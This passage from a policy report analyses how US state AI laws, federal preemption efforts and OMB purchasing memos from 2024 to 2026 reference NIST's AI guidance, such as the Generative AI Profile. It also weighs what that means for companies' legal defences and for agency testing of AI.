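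The company would then have to prove to the court that its own internal review discovered the violation and that it substantially complied with the profile or another recognised framework. A dated report from before the complaint would be good evidence of the discovery. Substantial compliance is harder to prove, because the act does not define "substantially", NIST does not certify compliance with the profile, and NIST expects organisations to choose the relevant actions from the 212 it suggests.

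The company would probably show the court which actions it chose, why it left out others and what records it kept. The attorney general could reply that if the company had really followed the advice on bias, it would have caught the setting before the tool went on sale.

The clause doesn't require the company to have fixed the violation. Read literally, it would protect a company that discovered a violation and didn't fix it, although a judge might reject that reading.

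Much therefore depends on how the attorney general interprets the act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won that office in Texas in November 2026, so the state's approach may change while the law is still new.

### Colorado removes NIST from its law

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, had a stricter defence. As IRMI explains, a company had to cure the violation as well as discover it, and comply with the latest version of the AI RMF and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an accepted alternative. It could discover the violation through red-teaming, as NIST defined or used that term. NIST never published dedicated red-teaming guidelines, so a company would have had to find the meaning in NIST's other documents.

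The defence never took effect. Legislators first postponed the act from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026, an AI developer challenged it in federal court. The US Justice Department intervened to support the challenge, according to Holland & Knight (2026). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April.

Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the change to criticism from the federal government and Polis. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments, according to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*.

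The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Businesses must tell people when they use it. After an unfavourable decision, the business has 30 days to explain the technology's role, and the person affected can ask for a human review. Developers must give business customers information about a system's training data, limitations and proper use.

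The new act does not mention any NIST document or risk framework. Such a reference was less necessary because the act imposes no duty to manage risk. Complying with the act is also not a defence to breaking any other law.

### The laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, became the model for laws in New York and Illinois. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the lapsed federal reporting duty. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further obligations. Only a handful of models exceeded the threshold in mid-2026, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers based elsewhere are also covered if people in the state can use their models.

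SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't require them to adopt any particular standard and does not appear to name a NIST document, so a developer could cite the Generative AI Profile, an ISO standard or both.

But a large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes. If the developer promises in that framework to follow NIST's secure development profile, California can enforce the promise, even though NIST wrote the profile as voluntary guidance. This gives companies a reason to describe their use of standards vaguely.

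According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share SB 53's core template, including its definitions and thresholds. They therefore probably treat standards similarly. Neither is known to name a NIST document.

SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. Cooley (2026) notes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires this. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have technical expertise in frontier AI safety.

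Frontier AI auditors have far less to draw on than financial auditors, who have long-established rules. They could use the lists of records in NIST's draft misuse-risk guidance, but only to supplement SB 315, because the audit mainly examines whether the developer complies with that statute and has adequate internal controls.

California took a different approach to outside checks in SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. It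 is not clear whether the verifiers will use NIST's documents.

| Law | Status | Who or what it covers | Reporting or audit duty | NIST or other standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | In force since 1 January 2026 | AI developed, deployed or offered in Texas | No routine duty; companies answer the attorney general's demands | Names the Generative AI Profile |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Replaced before it took effect | High-risk AI | Risk programmes and impact assessments | Named the AI RMF |
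| Colorado SB 26-189 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Technology that influences important decisions about people | Notices and explanations to the people affected; no audit | Neither |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; no audit | National standards in general |
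| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Independent assessment of AI systems | Framework for outside verification | Not clear |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Report serious incidents within 72 hours; no audit | Probably national standards in general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Report serious incidents; annual independent audit from 2028 | Probably national standards in general |

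Illinois's SB 315 also lets companies meet its requirements by complying with "equivalent" federal standards, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. NIST's current guidance is unlikely to qualify on its own, because it doesn't require reports or audits. But if Congress gave NIST's AI unit the power to set binding rules, those rules could replace the state's without any change to SB 315.

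### If NIST rewrites or withdraws the profile

No lawyer seems to have published a view on how a change to the NIST profile would affect the Texas defence. That leaves only the wording of the act, which has several gaps.

The defence refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, so companies can't rely indefinitely on advice from 2024. But the act has no transition period and doesn't say on what date a company must comply. Suppose the hiring company's manager changed the tool in March, NIST published a new profile in June, and the internal review found the problem in July. The attorney general could argue that the new profile applies because the defence depends on the discovery, which came in July. The company could answer that it had followed the only version that existed in March.

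Federal officials could also change the profile's content, which could weaken a Texas law without a vote in the Texas legislature. The Trump administration has told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. If NIST also cut the profile's advice on bias, a company could comply with the new version without testing for bias, then use that compliance to defend itself against a charge of discrimination.

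Courts in some states object to laws that adopt an outside body's future rules, because legislators have not approved those rules. The objection is weaker against the Texas law, which accepts other frameworks and doesn't require anyone to follow the NIST profile.

The act identifies the profile by its full title, which begins "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework". Under the September 2026 executive order, NIST would have to call a revised edition something like the "Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework". A court would probably treat the revised edition as a new version of the same document if NIST said it replaced the old one. The outcome would be less clear if NIST split the profile in two or merged it into the framework.

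The act refers to the most recent version of the profile "published by" NIST and doesn't say that it must still be in effect. If the profile is withdrawn, a company could argue that the 2024 edition is still the latest one published, and the attorney general could argue that a document NIST has withdrawn shouldn't protect anyone. The company has the better argument on the wording, but relying on it would be risky.

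NIST also publishes drafts, and the act doesn't specify that the version must be final. If NIST released a draft revision for comment, either side might claim that it was the most recent version. The sensible reading is that only a final edition counts, because NIST may change a draft after reading the comments.

A statute that named the misuse-risk guidance, AI 800-1, would have a bigger problem, because NIST had published it only as drafts. The words "most recent version" would refer to the second draft, the less demanding of the two, and "final version" might refer to nothing. None of these laws is known to name the guidance, but a developer could create the same difficulty for itself under SB 53 if its safety framework promised to follow AI 800-1 without specifying which draft.

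The Texas act also accepts "another" recognised framework, which solves most of these problems. A company worried about NIST's plans could adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which federal officials can't rewrite. The act doesn't say who has to recognise a framework, but an international standard that Colorado's legislature had also chosen would probably qualify. Keeping a dated copy of whichever document the company follows would help too.

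### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws on subjects within its constitutional powers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to discourage such laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

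The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify onerous state laws, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported in May 2026 that this work had stalled. By then, however, the task force existed and the Justice Department had joined the case against Colorado. Colorado replaced its act before any court decided whether it was constitutional. Federal pressure therefore helped remove the act's reference to a NIST document, although the federal government never formally preempted the act.

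On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on another theory, that federal law overrides a state law such as Colorado's "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The theory would be awkward to use against the Texas defence, because that defence protects companies that follow federal guidance.

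The White House had meanwhile proposed to Congress, in a legislative framework of 20 March 2026, that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). States would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, and could decide how to buy AI for their own use.

Such a law would threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which regulate the companies that build models. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor at Yeshiva University, said in AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) that it could remove some parts of Texas's AI code and leave others. The code's reference to the profile would have an effect only where the bans remained, because it provides a defence to them.

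Texas might not resist much if federal law prohibited state enforcement. In a statement filed with the signed copy of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), Governor Abbott said that in that case he would instruct agencies to do what was necessary to protect the state's federal funding.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have produced the leading bill. Their first version, a 269-page draft released in June, would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would also have required audits of large developers every six months and given NIST's AI unit a legal basis and $300 million over three years. The unit would have overseen developers instead of only advising them.

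In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, for developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the frontier laws, so the bill could remove the Illinois audits that might rely on NIST's guidance and the duty to explain how a company uses national standards. The Texas defence would be safer, because HB 149 deals mostly with harmful uses and the bill preserves rules for businesses that deploy AI.

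On 19 November, Trahan proposed a major change that she calls "floor preemption". State laws that protect people more than the federal act would stay in force, and weaker ones would be preempted. The full text was still unpublished at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Illinois audits might remain in force if they were stricter than the federal ones. Someone would have to decide which law protected people more, which could be difficult if a state had stricter audits but slower incident reporting.

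In early December 2026, no federal statute overrode these state laws. Democrats had won majorities in both houses of Congress and would take control in January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to overcome his veto.

The two sides also still disagreed about what a national law should do. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that companies need consistent rules across all 50 states. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year limit on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He plans to reintroduce a bill in the coming session that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols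 and report incidents.

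## Federal purchasing and company practice

Texas gives companies a reason to follow the Generative AI Profile. The federal government mostly didn't make NIST's guidance a condition of its own AI purchases, which would have given them another. In 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cited several NIST documents in its memos on AI, nearly always as optional guidance. OMB named none of them in its three main AI memos since then.

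| Memo | Subject | NIST's AI-related guidance cited | Force of the citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10, March 2024 | Agency use of AI | AI RMF | Advice |
| M-24-18, September 2024 | Buying AI | AI RMF, Generative AI Profile, SSDF, secure development profile, draft synthetic content report | Advice |
| M-25-21, April 2025 (replaced M-24-10) | Agency use of AI | None | None |
| M-25-22, April 2025 (replaced M-24-18) | Buying AI | None | None |
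| M-26-04, December 2025 | Buying large language models | None | None |

### NIST in the 2024 memos

M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt them, subject to extensions and waivers. Biden's order had told OMB to draw partly on the AI RMF, so some of the framework's ideas became mandatory for agencies through OMB's rules. OMB recommended the framework itself only as a source of further good practice. The memo could not cite NIST's companion documents because NIST released the first drafts a month later.

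By September those documents were available, and OMB's *M-24-18* (2024) shows how lightly OMB used them:

- The AI RMF offers "more specific advice and best practices" on managing risk.
- Agencies "may find it helpful" to consult the Generative AI Profile when identifying risks such as confabulation. The footnote links to the April draft, although NIST had published the final version two months earlier.
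- Agencies "may consider and adapt" the SSDF when securing the training of a model.
- The secure development profile appears in a footnote to that advice, as a source of additional practices.
- The draft synthetic content report appears in another footnote, as a survey of ways to mark AI-generated media.

The last footnote accompanied a requirement for any agency that bought general-purpose generative AI for several of its offices. The contract had to require the vendor to make realistic AI-generated images, audio and video identifiable, for example with watermarks or signed metadata. The NIST draft only described methods a vendor might use.

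This requirement hardly had time to take effect. The memo applied to solicitations issued on or after 23 March 2025, 180 days after its publication, and to existing contracts renewed from then on (OMB, 2024). Some terms had an earlier deadline in contracts for AI affecting rights or safety. OMB replaced the memo on 3 April 2025, 11 days after the main starting date.

M-24-18 also gave NIST's testing a larger role than NIST's written guidance. Where practicable, agencies buying facial recognition systems were supposed to require vendors by contract to submit the systems to NIST's evaluations. An accuracy score from NIST is harder to dispute than a vendor's claim to have followed a guideline.

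### The duties that survived

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, kept the idea of compulsory minimum practices. It merged the two earlier categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into a single "high-impact" category, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, housing or critical infrastructure. For these uses, agencies must:

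- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
- complete an impact assessment, including comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system;
- monitor its performance and any harmful effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
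- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them.

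Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the April 2025 memos as a continuation of earlier policy, and FedScoop reports that OMB preserved many aspects of Biden's approach. The main duties did carry over. The Federation of American Scientists also sees similarities, but describes the new model as more flexible and driven by the agencies.

M-25-21 makes some substantial changes to the 2024 rules, which required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. The new memo has no separate notice requirement, and people who don't know AI was involved are less likely to appeal. OMB also gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices, 16 months after the original deadline.

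OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, carried over parts of the purchasing rules in the same way.

| Contract subject | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Vendor gives the agency access and time, or supplies detailed results | Much the same |
| Test data | Agency chooses it and, if practicable, keeps it from the vendor | Much the same |
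| Training on agency data | Barred for public or commercial AI without the agency's consent | Much the same |
| Serious incidents | Vendor discloses them within 72 hours, or in a time suited to their severity, as far as practicable | No equivalent |
| Marking AI-generated media | Required for general-purpose generative AI bought for several offices | No equivalent |
| Tests for discrimination | Vendor supplies results, where appropriate | No specific term, though agencies must consider risks to civil rights |

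The new purchasing memo applied to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025. OMB had cancelled the old memo in April, so neither memo covered new solicitations for almost six months.

### Buying a tool to rank housing applications

M-25-21 presumes that software for ranking public housing applications is high-impact if a federal agency will rely mainly on its output. Under M-25-22, an agency seeking to buy such software should therefore tell bidders about the likely high-impact use and the documents it will need from them.

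The agency tests the winning tool on 1,000 old applications that the vendor has never seen. The tool makes a serious error on 4% of applications written in English and 12% of those translated from other languages (these figures are invented). In the impact assessment, the agency must record the potential harm and its plans to reduce it. The internal reviewer comments, and a named official signs to accept the remaining risk.

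Neither memo specifies whether 12% is too high. The AI RMF would give the agency an orderly way to decide, but it sets no threshold, and the 2025 memos don't require agencies to use it. The agency must still test, but OMB no longer recommends NIST's advice on how to do so.

### Contract terms for language models

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, added rules for buying large language models. It carries out Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires these models to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty.

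Every new solicitation for a language model must include terms on these principles. Agencies also have to request at least four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores;
- guides or other help for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

These terms have more force than the references to NIST documents in OMB's 2024 AI memos. Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

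Leading developers can easily meet the minimum request because they already publish usage policies and model cards. An agency can also ask for a vendor's bias evaluations, its red-teaming for biased output, and any changes it made to comply with foreign regulations, which could include the EU's AI Act. But OMB tells agencies to focus these extra requests on the two principles, so the requests are a poor way to learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

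Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its contracting staff a letter of instructions that May. The letter lists one NIST publication under "Other References", SP 800-59, which helps agencies identify national security systems and is not about AI.

### What software suppliers had to attest

The government had a stricter method for software security. In September 2022, in memo M-22-18, OMB told agencies to use software only from producers that attested to following secure development practices based on NIST's guidance. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released a standard form in March 2024. A chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed it to confirm that the company:

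- developed and built the software in secure environments;
- made a good-faith effort to maintain trusted supply chains for its source code;
- kept records of where its code and outside components came from;
- checked for vulnerabilities and had a process for dealing with them.

A company that couldn't confirm that it followed a practice could give the agency a plan to correct the problem. Knowingly making a false statement on the form, which was based on SSDF practices, could be a crime.

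The form came out four months before NIST's final secure development profile, SP 800-218A, and did not cover training data or model weights, so an AI company could truthfully attest to the security of its code without checking its training data for poisoning. There is no sign that the government later added the profile's AI tasks to the form.

OMB ended the government-wide requirement in January 2026 with memo M-26-05. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs from suppliers and can still use the form. Trump had already dropped a planned contract rule on proof of secure development in his June 2025 order directing NIST to update the SSDF.

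An agency could still write the profile's tasks into a contract, but no standard federal clause is known to include them. The clearest reference to the profile in federal purchasing policy is therefore the footnote in M-24-18, a memo that is no longer in force.

NIST's general security controls have a firmer basis in federal rules. M-25-22 requires an official to authorise an AI system before an agency operates it, under information security rules that rely on NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53. In January 2026 NIST published a draft outline for "control overlays", which would adapt that catalogue to AI. If NIST finishes them, agencies could apply them through the approval process they already have to follow.

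### CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the whole government. It also runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can try AI models before making procurement decisions. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (18 March 2026), CAISI agreed to help evaluate the performance, security and functionality of models on the platform.

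GSA says CAISI will supply tools and advice on choosing benchmarks, interpreting the scores and testing models in real federal work. The two agencies also plan to write evaluation guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST says the work will include guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards.

This could fill a gap in the 2025 memos, which require agencies to test AI but give little detail on how. The housing agency, for example, could use a checklist to decide how many translated applications it needs for a reliable result. Small agencies would benefit most because few have their own evaluation specialists. Shared tests should also prevent agencies from each paying for the same work.

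CAISI's role is advisory. Neither announcement gives it a veto over purchases or makes a CAISI test a condition of sale, and neither mentions the Generative AI Profile or the misuse-risk guidance. The announcements describe plans, so they don't show that better testing has changed which models any agency chooses.

### Evidence that companies use the documents

NIST wrote three documents for AI developers: the Generative AI Profile, the misuse-risk guidance and the secure development profile. There is little evidence that any of them has affected developers' decisions, such as which data to discard, which test to run or whether to delay a release. A developer can cite a NIST document in its safety framework without changing anything it does.

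It is not clear whether any frontier developer relied on NIST's guidance for a safety framework or system card in 2025 or 2026. Similar practices would not prove that one did, since a developer that tests its model with novices and red-teams its safeguards may have followed the misuse-risk guidance or the EU Code, or may already have been doing these things. The leading developers also belonged to the consortium that advised NIST, so they probably had some influence on the guidance.

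Participation in NIST's work is easier to document. In March 2026 NIST reported that CAISI had agreements with three frontier developers and that the AI consortium had more than 290 member organisations. The agreements do not commit a company to follow the Generative AI Profile.

The trade associations' claim that companies had spent heavily on the AI RMF is some evidence that companies used the framework, but not that they used the three later documents. The Secure Controls Framework's mapping of the Generative AI Profile could save a compliance team weeks of work, but it doesn't show how many companies have used it or whether any added a control because of it.

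No survey or audit seems to have measured whether any of the three documents changed what developers do. A convincing study would need dated records from before and after publication. For example, it would be good evidence of an effect if a company began tracing the origins of its training data in August 2024 and gave the secure development profile as the reason in its internal records. A survey that only asked companies whether they "align with NIST" would mostly measure how many of them cite the guidance.

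Researchers have more public records to study for agencies than for companies. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish plans for complying with the memo every two years until 2036, and most must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. FedScoop reports that many agencies have disclosed how they manage AI risks, including how they decide which uses are high-impact. Those records could show whether agencies still use the AI RMF now that OMB has stopped recommending it.
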